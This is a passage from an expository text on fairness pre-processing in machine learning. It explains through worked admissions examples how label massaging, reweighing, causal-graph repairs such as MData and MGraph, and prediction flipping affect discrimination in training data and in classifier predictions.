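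A better ranker would also use test results. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, the pass marks are 80 in medicine and 60 in computer science, and the ranker orders applicants by their distance from the pass mark. Massaging would promote women who scored up to six points below the pass mark and demote men who scored up to six points above it. The table gives acceptance rates as percentages and effects in percentage points, where a positive effect favours men.

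| | Recorded labels | Massaged, ranker uses program only | Massaged, ranker uses distance from pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in medicine | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Men in medicine | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Women in computer science | 40 | 70 | 46 |
| Men in computer science | 40 | 37.5 | 34 |
| All women | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| All men | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Total effect of S | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of S | 0 | −22.5 | −12 |
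| Effect through program | 12 | 22.5 | 12 |

With either ranker, massaging removes the total effect by creating a direct effect against men that cancels the effect through the program. The first ranker does more damage, and no man gets into medicine. If women kept their programs but had the men's new acceptance rates, only 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 7.5% of them would get in, compared with 30%. The second ranker spreads the changes evenly, but men still need a test score 12 points higher than women in the same program.

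Anyone who accepts program choice as an explanation will see this as new discrimination against men. Someone who thinks women should not have ended up in the more selective program may see the 12 points as compensation. The total effect is zero on both views, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, the total effect does not isolate the direct effect.

The direct effect is also an average, so it can hide differences between groups. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a start-up company, men are 20 percentage points more likely to get a job than equally qualified women among young applicants, and 20 points less likely among older ones. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect of sex is zero, even though the company uses sex in every decision.

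The crude ranker also affects the classifier's label equation. In its massaged labels, the acceptance rate for both sexes together is 16% in medicine and 44% in computer science, compared with 20% and 40% in the recorded labels, so the difference between the programs grows from 20 to 28 points. A classifier without access to sex that accepted applicants at these rates would accept 38.4% of men and 21.6% of women, a gap of almost 17 points, compared with the original 12. With the better ranker, the gap would shrink to about 8 points. Zhang, Wu and Wu derive a bound on the discrimination that can remain in predictions after the training labels reach parity.

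### Shared causes

The risk difference does not equal the total effect if something causes both S and the label. This is seldom a serious worry when S is sex, since few things in a typical dataset could influence it, but such common causes are often present when S is citizenship, ethnicity or a medical diagnosis. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which may affect both students' chances of an ADHD diagnosis and their results in science and mathematics. Students with and without the diagnosis could then have different results even if schools treated them identically.

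In such cases, Plečko and Bareinboim show, the gap has two parts:

risk difference = total effect + spurious part

The spurious part comes from causes that the group and the label share. Massaging brings the sum of the spurious part and the total effect to zero, but the total effect itself may not be zero.

We can illustrate this with the university's numbers by letting S be citizenship and X be whether a person was born in the country. Suppose that 40% of native-born and 20% of foreign-born job candidates succeed, whether or not they are citizens, because the job requires fluency in the local language. Of the citizens, 80% are native-born, and of the non-citizens, 80% are foreign-born. The table of data is the same as for the university, with a gap of 12 points. But here X (birthplace) influences S (citizenship), whereas at the university S (sex) influenced X (program choice). Making a candidate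 a citizen would not change the employer's decision, so the total effect of citizenship is zero and the whole gap is spurious.

Massaging makes the same 60 pairs of flips as before. With a ranker that uses only birthplace, the success rate becomes 0% for foreign-born citizens, 20% for foreign-born non-citizens, 37.5% for native-born citizens and 70% for native-born non-citizens. Half of all candidates are native-born, so 18.75% would succeed if everyone were a citizen and 45% would if nobody were. The risk difference in the labels is now zero, but citizenship has a total effect of 26 points against citizens, where it had none before.

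The estimated effect of sex on income can depend heavily on the direction of the arrows in the causal model. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the US census income data twice. They first treated education as a common cause of sex and income, and working hours as a consequence of sex. In this model, about 16 points of a gap of about 19 were a direct effect. They then treated relationship within the household and native country as the common causes, and working hours and occupation as consequences of sex. The gap was 17.4 points in the second model, but the total effect was only 0.5, and they conclude from this model that there is no substantial discrimination.

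That conclusion is hard to accept, because it requires relationship, with its values "husband" and "wife", to come before sex. If relationship is instead a consequence of sex, which is much more plausible, the analysis has counted part of the effect of sex as spurious. Massaging does not require anyone to draw these arrows, which makes it easy to use, but the causal meaning of its result still depends on them.

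### Selected samples

A dataset may also leave out part of the population for reasons related to both S and the label. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a bank that knows who repaid a loan only among the people it approved. They also consider a firm so well known for discrimination that women know not to apply. Comparing its applicants with its hires could make that firm look fair.

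Suppose 100 men and 100 women are interested in a job, with test scores spread evenly from 1 to 100 in each group. The firm hires men who score above 50 and women who score above 75. All the men apply, but women who score 50 or less do not. The firm hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 25 of 50 female applicants, so the risk difference among applicants is zero. Among everyone interested in the job, the total effect of sex is 25 percentage points. The proof does not apply to the applicants because sex and test scores are related among them, although the two were independent in the population.

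Massaging would calculate K = 0 and change no labels, not even those of the 25 female applicants whom the firm would have hired if they had been men. Massaging can also change labels when the decision was fair, if selection creates a gap among applicants. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 fairness benchmark datasets that involve real decisions and found selection bias in 85% of them.

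## Why clean training labels do not guarantee fair predictions

Massaging brings the risk difference of the training labels to zero, but the classifier is used to make decisions about new people. Zhang, Wu and Wu prove with a short calculation that a model can be biased against a group even if its training data are unbiased. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) claims that this cannot happen. Kamiran and Calders made a weaker claim, that clean training data would likely lead to less discriminatory predictions.

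### Error bias

Compare a classifier's predictions with its own training labels. In each group, the number of favourable predictions equals the number of favourable labels, plus the false positives (people it accepts despite an unfavourable label), minus the false negatives (people it rejects despite a favourable label). Dividing by the size of the group turns these numbers into rates, and subtracting the deprived group's rate from the favoured group's gives

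risk difference of predictions = risk difference of labels + error bias

The error bias is

(false positives − false negatives in the favoured group) / n_f − (false positives − false negatives in the deprived group) / n_d

The identity holds exactly for any classifier and any labels, so if the labels have a risk difference of zero, any risk difference in the predictions is error bias.

After massaging, three of the five male job applicants and three of the five female applicants have a favourable label. Suppose the learning algorithm uses only the type of job and predicts the more common label for each type. All four board applicants have a favourable label, compared with one of the three in healthcare and one of the three in education, so the classifier accepts the board applicants, three men and one woman, and rejects everyone else. It matches eight of the ten labels. Both errors are false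 negatives for women, which makes the error bias 0 − (−2/5), or 40 points.

Massaging still helped, because the same algorithm trained on the recorded labels would accept everyone outside education and produce a gap of 60 points. An algorithm that used ethnicity could have matched all ten massaged labels and had no error bias.

The distribution of a classifier's errors matters more than their number. A classifier that is often wrong has no error bias if its false positives and false negatives cancel out within each group. Error bias can also offset discrimination in the labels, so predictions can be equal even without clean labels.

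Shome and colleagues' results are compatible with the identity. They trained four kinds of model on eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, 50 times each. The gap in the labels and the gap in the predictions mostly rose and fell together when the training samples were smaller and varied more in composition, but the relationship was weak with the full training sets. The gap in the labels may therefore be a useful early warning of a gap in the predictions, but a correlation does not mean that one gap reaches zero when the other does.

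### Hidden attributes and cut-offs

One source of error bias is that the finished classifier must work without S. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) consider a model that has learned the probabilities of the cleaned labels well and predicts the favourable outcome with those probabilities. If the model can use S, its predictions have the same group rates as the labels. If it cannot, the rates are guaranteed to match only when S adds no information about the label beyond the other attributes.

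Massaged labels break that condition because S is an input to the new label equation. Massaging can promote a woman and demote a man whose other attributes are identical, but a classifier without S has to treat them alike, so it can learn only the average of the two corrections. This is why the sex-blind classifier at the unbiased university kept a gap of almost 17 points after massaging with the cruder ranker.

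Even a classifier that uses S can make unfair predictions if it turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. In the same massaged records, the women who applied to computer science are the only group in which most people have a favourable label. A classifier that predicts the more common label for each combination of sex and program accepts only this group, so it accepts 20% of the women and none of the men. Trained on the recorded labels, it would have rejected everyone, since neither program accepted more than 40% of its applicants. Massaging has therefore created a 20-point gap against men in the predictions.

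A strict cut-off had a similar effect in the fraud experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

### From the training set to new people

The identity describes the training set, which is only a sample. To extend it to new people, Zhang, Wu and Wu prove that for any margin t,

P( |risk difference for new people| ≤ |risk difference of labels + error bias| + t ) ≥ 1 − δ(t)

The sum of the labels' risk difference and the error bias is the gap in the predictions on the training set. The margin t allows for the luck of the sample, and δ(t) is an upper limit on the chance that the margin is too small. If the learning algorithm chooses among H candidate classifiers,

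δ(t) = 4 × H² × e^(−t² × n_d × n_f / n)

The limit falls as the groups grow, and for a fixed total it is lowest when they are equal in size. It rises with H because the algorithm chose its classifier using this same sample. Among many candidates, some will have a much smaller gap in the sample than in the population, so the limit must cover the case where the algorithm picked one of them.

With 10,000 people in two equal groups and 1,000 candidates, n_d × n_f / n is 2,500. A margin of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, gives δ = 4,000,000 × e^(−25), which is about 0.00006. A margin of 0.05 gives 4,000,000 × e^(−6.25), or about 7,700. Since no probability exceeds 1, this second value provides no guarantee. The table shows the margin needed to limit the chance of failure to 5%.

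| People | Smaller group's share | Candidate classifiers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.142 |
| 29,200 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 728,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.010 |

Many learning algorithms choose from infinitely many classifiers. For these, the formula replaces H with a term based on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear rules with nine attributes have a VC dimension of 10, and with 10,000 people in equal groups they need a margin of about 0.18.

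Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Adding up the chances of failure in the two groups lowers the limit from 4 × H² to 4 × H, but with a margin of 0.05 the limit is still 7.7 in the example.

Testing the classifier on people whose data was not used to train it helps far more. The number of candidate classifiers then drops out of the formula, because nobody used the new sample to choose among them. With 10,000 new people in equal groups, the chance that a margin of 0.05 fails is at most 4 × e^(−6.25), or about 0.8%. The test requires only each person's group and the classifier's prediction, not their true outcome.

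### Changing labels or changing attributes

A corollary extends the bound to cleaned data. It applies when a method changes only the labels, and the new labels' risk difference plus the new classifier's error bias is within a chosen threshold. The gap in predictions for new people is then within that threshold plus t, with the same probability as before. Zhang, Wu and Wu conclude that pre-processing should change only the labels if it is to guarantee non-discriminatory predictions.

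One argument is that new applicants arrive with unaltered attributes. If a method changes the attributes in the training data, predictions on the cleaned data describe a population on which the classifier will never be used.

Reweighing does this even though it changes no records, and the shift can be much larger than at the unbiased university. Among the ten applicants, all the women who applied for education jobs failed, so reweighing gives women's applications for those jobs less weight. The table gives the share of each sex that applied for each type of job.

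| Job type | Women, recorded | Women, weighted | Men, recorded | Men, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 20% | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Education | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm that uses only job type would learn from the weighted data to accept board and healthcare applicants. In the weighted data, that rule accepts all the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 40 points. Among applicants like the original ten, it accepts all the men but only 40% of the women, so the gap is 60 points, the same as with no correction.

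But the corollary gives massaging less of an advantage than it seems to. By the identity, the labels' risk difference plus the error bias equals the risk difference of the predictions on the training inputs, because the labels cancel out. A user can calculate that figure by running any classifier on the original records, whatever data it learned from. The bound holds for all the candidate classifiers at once, so it also applies to one trained on reweighed data, as long as the user measures the gap on unweighted records. In the example, this calculation would immediately show the 60-point gap. Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination this way from the start, since they tested every classifier on unaltered data.

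A method that changes attributes can also change those of new people, as Calmon and colleagues designed theirs to do. It learns a randomised rule that alters attributes and labels, and it limits how much any one person's record can change. A new person's label is still unknown, so a version of the rule alters only their attributes before the model makes a prediction. If the sample is large enough, the limit on discrimination then approximately holds for new people, but either the model must use S or the rule must meet a further condition that makes it harder to compute.

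A test of the method used data on about 5,000 criminal defendants, with reoffending as the label. The method reduced the recorded rate of reoffending from 59.3% to 40.4% for African-American men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men, and left the rates for African-American and white women unchanged at 39.3% and 36.7%. These are rates in the altered data, not in a model's predictions. A common alteration moved defendants under 25 into the 25–45 age category. If the same rule were applied to a new defendant, it would sometimes enter the wrong age, with a probability that depends on race and sex. The method therefore needs S (here, race and sex) for every new case, even if the model never receives it.

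*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) offers further evidence that changing attributes can work. It adapts the data to approximate a world without discrimination and trains models on the adapted data. Across 25 simulations, two ways of adapting the data led to predictions that approximately satisfied four fairness measures at once, including equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates. These results are for people in the adapted data, so they would not carry over to new people whose attributes have not been adapted.

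### Correcting the predictions as well

Zhang, Wu and Wu propose a two-phase method to deal with error bias. The first phase changes the labels, by massaging or another method, until their risk difference is below the threshold. The second trains a classifier on the new labels and, if the gap in its predictions is still too large, adjusts the predictions. Doing both at once is difficult because the error bias changes whenever the labels do. For the same reason, a user cannot offset the error bias by measuring it and massaging the labels until their risk difference is past zero by that amount.

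The second phase uses a simple algorithm called RandomFlip. If a group has more false positives than false negatives, RandomFlip randomly changes some of that group's acceptances to rejections. If the group has more false negatives, it randomly changes some rejections to acceptances. The classifier that accepted only board applicants rejected four women, two of whom were false negatives. RandomFlip would accept each rejected woman with a probability of one half, regardless of her qualifications. This would raise the women's expected acceptance rate to three in five, the same as the men's.

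Zhang, Wu and Wu tested the method on semi-synthetic data. They fitted a causal model to US census income data, with 11 attributes reduced to two values each, and treated that model as the truth. This let them calculate the discrimination in the whole population, which a real dataset does not allow. It was 0.13. They then drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes and aimed for a gap of at most 0.05.

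Without correction, decision trees had an average gap of 0.130 to 0.139 in the population, and support vector machines, another kind of classifier, had one of 0.120 to 0.150. The training-set averages were within 0.007 of these figures, so on average the training-set gap was much closer to the population gap than the bound guarantees. With a threshold of 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, the bound would allow a gap of 0.15, which is at least as large as the average gaps without correction.

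The next table gives the average results after correction, with decision trees as the classifiers. The last column is for attribute repair, which changes the other attributes so that they reveal less about S. Those classifiers also went through random flipping.

| Training set size | Labels after massaging | Predictions after massaging | Predictions after massaging and flipping | Predictions after attribute repair and flipping |
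|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Massaging left almost no discrimination in the labels but removed only about half of it from the predictions. Twenty times as much data hardly changed the remaining gap, so small samples were not the main cause. The gap also varied widely between training sets. With 10,000 people, its standard deviation was almost 0.06, about as large as its average. Random flipping reduced the average gap to well below the threshold and the standard deviation to about 0.02.

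The comparison with attribute repair is less informative. Zhang, Wu and Wu repaired the training data but measured predictions for people with unrepaired attributes, which is the mismatch they warn about in their theory. The result is a good reason not to repair the training data alone, but it does not show how well the method works when new people's records are repaired too.

RandomFlip flips predictions at different rates in each group, so it needs to know each new person's group, a requirement Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid. If a user accepts this requirement, massaging is no longer essential, because flipping predictions could equalise the acceptance rates of a classifier trained on the recorded labels. Massaging would still reduce the number of predictions that need flipping. Zhang, Wu and Wu report no accuracy figures, so whether this makes the final classifier more accurate is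 an open question.

There are also better ways to adjust predictions than at random. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start with a trained model that scores each person. For each group, they work out which combinations of true and false positive rates are possible with different cut-offs or random mixtures of them. They then choose the combination that meets the fairness requirements with the least loss of accuracy, and reach it by changing as few predictions as possible. On data about reoffending and income, they approximately satisfied three fairness criteria at once, with few changes and a nearly minimal loss of accuracy. Their method also uses S for every prediction.

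### How well other kinds of cleaning carry over

In tests of reweighing, a gap in the predictions also remained after the training data had been cleaned. *Reweighting is not Harmless* describes simulations in which 10% of one group had positive labels, compared with either 7% or 13.5% of the other. The weights made group and label independent in the training data, but they only about halved the gap in a logistic regression's predictions for new people, from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points in one case and from 4.1 to 2.1 in the other.

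The weights were too weak to remove the whole group effect. Neither of the obvious explanations applies, because the model had access to group membership and the other attributes did not depend on it. Logistic regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Among people with the same other attributes, the groups' log-odds differed by 0.7. Reweighing uses the overall rates, 13.5% and 10%, whose log-odds differ by only 0.34, so about half of the group effect remained.

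Reweighing made one decision tree less fair by another measure. The gap between the groups in the share of positive cases the tree missed grew from 0.3 points to 4.3 points and changed direction.

How much unfairness remains after pre-processing depends on the dataset. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) combines pre-processing with later corrections for XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees. Pre-processing alone was enough on the reoffending data, where the uncorrected model was already quite fair. On the census income data, a further correction during or after training made the model fairer. *Where to Intervene?* suggests that cleaner inputs do not improve fairness much. When its synthetic records contained less privacy noise, models became more useful, but the effect of pre-processing on fairness hardly changed.

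Judging a method by its training data can also make it look worse than it is. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* measures a gap of 19.5 points in the census income labels both before and after attribute repair, and concludes that repair achieves little on its own. But attribute repair does not change labels, so the gap in the labels would stay the same even if repair made predictions fairer. The paper measures the gap in predictions only for reweighing, which brought it closer to zero at most cut-offs but did not remove it.

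### When the population changes

All of these results assume that new people come from the same population as the training data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when the rate of positive outcomes changes by a different amount in each group. They assume that people with a given outcome in a given group still have the same mix of attributes as before. The classifier's true and false positive rates then stay the same, and each group's acceptance rate is

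acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

where the base rate is the share of the group with a positive outcome.

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and in both groups a bank's classifier accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It accepts 50% of each group. If a recession reduces the share who would repay to 40% in one group, the unchanged classifier accepts 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of that group, which is 6 percentage points lower than in the other group.

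Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is almost unavoidable. A classifier can have equal acceptance rates before and after such a change only if its predictions are unrelated to the outcome or the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other exactly. If a classifier's true and false positive rates are equal across groups, they stay equal after the change, as the bank's do. However, measuring those rates requires reliable outcomes, and people who use massaging usually doubt their labels.

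To restore equal acceptance rates, Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from the attributes of new people, adjust the scores, and set a separate cut-off for each group, which again requires S at prediction time. A user who wants to keep S out of individual decisions can still record it separately and recalculate the risk difference as new applicants arrive. If the difference grows, the user needs labels from the new population. Massaging the old labels again will not help, because K depends only on the old data.

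## Choosing labels to change with a causal graph

Massaging removes the total effect of S on the labels. When men and women choose different university programs, this can mean treating men and women in the same program unequally. A user with a causal graph can target the direct effect instead. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses the graph to decide which people to compare, then changes labels only where similar men and women had different chances of a positive label.

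### Which comparisons are valid

Their first example is a university that considers an applicant's program and test score but ignores sex. Women mostly apply to computer science, and men mostly apply to electrical engineering, which accepts more people.

| Test score | Program | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Computer science | 90 of 450 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Low | Electrical engineering | 60 of 150 (40%) | 180 of 450 (40%) |
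| High | Computer science | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| High | Electrical engineering | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

Overall, the university accepts 37% of the women and 47% of the men. (The paper prints 46% for men, but its table gives 47%.) Test scores don't seem to explain the gap, since men's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher among both low and high scorers, which seems to confirm discrimination. But within each program, men and women are accepted at the same rate, and this remains true when applicants to each program are also grouped by score.

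Test scores alone are a bad basis for comparison because they leave open the path from sex through program to admission. Zhang, Wu and Wu call a valid basis a block set. It must block every path that still connects S and Y after the arrow from S to Y is deleted, whichever way the path's arrows point. It also must not contain any consequence of the label, because grouping people by a consequence of the decision partly sorts them by the decision itself.

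An attribute in the middle of a chain, like program in this example, blocks the path if the set includes it, and so does a common cause. But an attribute that two arrows on the path point to blocks the path unless the set includes it.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, give an example of this reversal. A college accepts all highly qualified applicants and nobody else. Half of the 100 women and half of the 100 men are highly qualified, so it accepts 50 of each. Both sex and qualifications influence which department people apply to. Department A has 10 male applicants, all highly qualified, and 50 female applicants, 40 of them highly qualified. It therefore accepts 100% of its men and 80% of its women, while department B accepts 44% of its men and 20% of its women. Both departments appear to discriminate against women, although neither does. Local massaging,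 with department as the explanatory attribute, would flip about 23 labels in these fair records.

### Why the label's direct causes are enough

A graph can have many block sets, and a dataset that passes the test for one may fail it for another. Zhang, Wu and Wu show this with a second set of admissions records. They set the threshold for discrimination, τ, at 0.05 (5 percentage points), a figure they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. In the table, a positive gap favours men.

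| Program and test score | Women accepted | Men accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 135 of 450 (30%) | 54 of 150 (36%) | 6 |
| Computer science, high | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −10 |
| Electrical engineering, low | 240 of 600 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 5 |
| Electrical engineering, high | 180 of 300 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −10 |

The university accepts about 43% of each sex. Within each program the rates are also equal, at about 38% in computer science and 47% in electrical engineering. Yet among applicants with the same program and score, the rates for men and women always differ by at least 5 percentage points. Low-scoring women do worse than low-scoring men, while high-scoring women do better than high-scoring men. The paper suggests that the advantage for high-scoring women could be reverse discrimination, or that the university could have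 deliberately rejected strong male applicants to hide its bias against weaker female ones.

Checking every block set could take exponentially long, but the authors prove that one is enough. It consists of the label's direct causes other than S, here program and test score. Call this set Q. The gap in any subgroup of any other block set is a weighted average of gaps in the subgroups of Q:

gap in subgroup b = sum over q of P(q | b) × gap in subgroup q

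In computer science, 60% of applicants have a low score and 40% a high one, so the gap is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 points. An average of numbers between −5 and 5 is also between −5 and 5, so if every subgroup of Q passes, every other valid comparison passes too. If a subgroup of Q fails, that alone is evidence of discrimination, because Q is itself a block set.

This test is stricter than measuring the direct effect, which is an average over the whole population. In the second set of records, the total and direct effects of sex are both within 0.2 points of zero.

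### Two ways to repair the labels

MData, the simpler of the two repairs, flips labels in each subgroup of Q whose gap exceeds the threshold. The number of flips is

flips = number of women in the subgroup × (size of the gap − τ), rounded up

If men are ahead, MData promotes that many rejected women, and if women are ahead, it demotes that many accepted women. It never changes a man's label. With a threshold of 0.05, the second set of records needs 35 flips:

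- Among low scorers in computer science, 450 × 0.01 = 4.5, so MData promotes 5 women.
- Among high scorers in computer science, 300 × 0.05 = 15, so it demotes 15 women.
- Among low scorers in electrical engineering, the gap is exactly 5 points, so it flips nothing.
- Among high scorers in electrical engineering, it demotes 15 women.

Three of the four subgroups end with a gap of exactly 5 points. The paper's criterion requires a gap below 5, so each needs one more flip. The women's overall acceptance rate falls from 42.7% to 41.2%, while the men's stays at 42.5%. Ordinary massaging would do almost nothing here, since K is less than 1.

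The two methods also give different results for the universities in earlier sections. At the unbiased university, where program choice explains the whole gap, massaging flips 60 pairs of labels and MData flips none. At the university with a 10-point gap in each program, MData promotes 40 women in medicine and 10 in computer science, which halves both gaps. With a threshold of zero, it would promote 100 women, as many as situation testing does.

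Within a subgroup, MData picks people at random, whereas massaging starts with borderline cases. The graph implies that everyone of the same sex in a subgroup had the same chance of acceptance, so no recorded attribute makes one person more borderline than another. Random choice also leaves the label with the same direct causes as before, while massaging adds the ranker's attributes to them.

The other repair, MGraph, rewrites the label's probability table, which lists the chance of a favourable label for each combination of S and Q. This table is the label equation in another form. MGraph looks for the new table P′ that minimises

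sum over s, q and y of β × [P′(y | s, q) − P(y | s, q)]²

subject to the gap in every subgroup being smaller than τ. The weight β depends on how common the combination is. A problem like this, with a squared objective and linear limits, is called a quadratic program, and standard software can solve it efficiently. MGraph then generates a new dataset from the graph, with the new table for the label and the old tables for everything else.

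In the admissions example, β is the square of the combination's share of all applicants. Among high scorers in computer science, women outnumber men three to one, so the women's weight is nine times the men's. The smallest weighted change that narrows the gap by 5 points therefore raises the men's rate by 4.5 points and lowers the women's by 0.5. That changes about 6 labels, compared with MData's 15. Across all the subgroups, MGraph changes about 14 labels instead of 35, and most of them belong to men, the smaller group.

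### Results on census data

Zhang, Wu and Wu learned a causal graph from each of two census datasets with the PC algorithm, which tests whether two attributes remain related after accounting for others. They restricted the direction of the arrows by placing sex, age, and race or country of birth before education, and education before everything else.

In the US data, known as Adult, they reduced each attribute to two values to keep the computation manageable. All the other attributes were direct causes of income, which gave 376 subgroups with at least one person. Men were ahead by more than 5 points in 90 subgroups, and women were ahead by more than 5 points in 49. In the Dutch data, only education and age were direct causes of having a high-income occupation. Men were ahead in all 12 subgroups, by 6 to 44 points.

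The next table compares the repairs at a threshold of 0.05. Local preferential sampling deletes and duplicates records within each group that shares a value of an explanatory attribute.

| Method | Adult: records changed | Adult: subgroups still over the threshold | Dutch: records changed | Dutch: subgroups still over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGraph | 676 | None | 8,776 | None |
| MData | 790 | None | 8,838 | None |
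| Local massaging | 31,506 | 97 of 376 | 30,032 | 4 of 12 |
| Local preferential sampling | 14,962 | 108 of 376 | 19,998 | 8 of 12 |

In the Adult data, local massaging changed about 40 times as many records as MData and still left discrimination in a quarter of the subgroups. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. No single attribute in either dataset is a block set, so each comparison was invalid. They also corrected for the attributes one after another, and a later correction can undo an earlier one.

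The comparison is somewhat unfair to local massaging, which Žliobaitė and colleagues designed for one explanatory attribute (or one set of clusters) at a time. Local massaging is also meant to remove the whole unexplained gap, while MGraph and MData stop at a threshold of 5 points. The threshold cannot explain most of the difference, though, because MData still changed only 1,136 records in the Adult data when Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 2.5 points. They measured the changes to the data but did not train classifiers on the changed data, so the results do not show how much discrimination would remain in predictions.

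The Dutch findings are also more convincing evidence of discrimination than the American ones. MData made more than 700 changes per failing subgroup in the Dutch data, but fewer than six in the Adult data. This suggests that most of the failing subgroups in the Adult data were small, and gaps in small groups can easily arise by chance.

To allow for chance, the paper proposes a relaxed test that requires only a chosen share of gaps to be below the threshold. It estimates the share below the threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a minimum for any distribution with a known mean and variance. For the Adult data, this minimum is 26% of gaps below 15 points. The bound is very weak, since 63% of subgroups (237 of 376) were already within 5 points. Failing the relaxed test is therefore weak evidence that the data are discriminatory.

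### Indirect discrimination

MGraph and MData do not remove effects that pass through other attributes, even if those effects are unjustified. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, by the same three researchers, addresses such effects. In its example, race can influence a bank's lending decision in three ways: directly, through the applicant's zip code, and through income. If the bank has a good reason to consider income but not zip code, only the direct effect and the effect through zip code are discriminatory.

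The method measures each kind of discrimination as a path-specific effect, which is the change in the chance of a favourable label when S changes along some paths and stays the same along the others. At the university with a 10-point gap in each program, the direct effect is 10 points. If women chose programs as men do but kept their acceptance rate in each program, 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35% = 31% of them would get in instead of 19%, so the effect through program is 12 points. A user who considers program choice an unacceptable influence would list it as a redlining attribute, and both effects would then exceed the 5-point threshold. The removal algorithm modifies the data to eliminate both kinds of discrimination before anyone trains a classifier.

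The direct effect can always be calculated from the data if the graph is right, but an indirect effect sometimes cannot. Suppose income influences both where people live and whether they get a loan. Suppose also that the path from race through income and zip code to the loan is discriminatory, but the path from race through income straight to the loan is acceptable. Separating the two effects requires knowing what would happen if a person had one income when choosing a home and another when applying for a loan, which is impossible to observe because each person has only one income.

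### Recomputing a person's label

All the repairs so far adjust rates and leave the choice of individuals partly to chance. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Oneto and Chiappa (2020) describe a correction that recalculates each person's outcome as if S had a different value along the unfair paths, while keeping everything particular to that person, including luck, the same.

In a simple linear model of an admissions score, S is 0 for women and 1 for men, Q is the applicant's qualifications, and D is the percentage of applicants that the chosen department accepts. The two ε terms stand for chance and everything else outside the model.

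D = 20 + 10 × S + ε_D

Y = 3 × S + 0.5 × Q + 0.4 × D + ε_Y

Suppose a woman has qualifications of 60, applies to a department that accepts 25% of its applicants, and receives a score of 42. The equations give ε_D = 25 − 20 = 5 and ε_Y = 42 − 30 − 10 = 2 for her.

If only the direct path is unfair, we set S to 1 in just the first term of the second equation, which raises her score by 3 to 45. Oneto and Chiappa also consider the view that the path through the department is unfair, because society discourages women from applying to certain departments. Correcting this path too changes her D to 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, which adds another 0.4 × 10 = 4 points and brings her score to 49. If the pass mark were 47, she would be accepted only under the second correction. Her qualifications stay at 60 in both cases, even if sex influenced them, because this model's user has accepted that influence as fair.

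In a linear model, the correction adds the same amount to every woman's score, so only the women just below the pass mark get a different result. This gives a causal reason for promoting borderline cases first, as massaging does. Unlike massaging, the correction does not demote anyone, because it takes the treatment of men as the standard.

The calculation is harder when the data record only acceptance or rejection. Many values of ε_Y could have led to the same rejection, so the record does not determine the person's ε_Y. When a model's random terms cannot be worked out exactly, Oneto and Chiappa draw many values that fit the person's record, recalculate the outcome for each, and take the average. They point out that such methods, developed to correct a model's outputs, could also produce fair training data, although the methods' developers had not tested this use.

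### Repair without a full graph

A complete causal graph is difficult to obtain. On the Adult data, the PC algorithm took 52 seconds with two values per attribute but 75 minutes with the original values. Salimi and colleagues only ask the user to sort the attributes into admissible ones, through which S may legitimately influence the outcome, and inadmissible ones. Their system, Capuchin, then repairs the data so that, among people with the same admissible attributes, the label is unrelated to S and to the inadmissible attributes.

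Capuchin treats this as a database problem and adds or deletes whole records instead of changing labels. In the biased university's medicine program, the records show 120 accepted and 680 rejected women, and 50 accepted and 150 rejected men. One version of the repair, independent coupling, gives both sexes the program's overall acceptance rate of 17%. It adds records for 16 accepted women and 16 rejected men, and removes records for 16 rejected women and 16 accepted men. Flipping 16 pairs of labels would give the same totals.

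In general, Salimi and colleagues want the repair that adds and deletes the fewest records. In medicine this would mean deleting about 24 accepted men, which lowers the men's acceptance rate to the women's 15%. Unlike relabelling, deleting these men changes the mix of applicants, as reweighing does. The researchers prove that fairness in the repaired data carries over to new people if, among people with the same admissible attributes, the repair doesn't change the distribution of S and the inadmissible attributes. Independent coupling satisfies this condition exactly, and their other methods only approximately.

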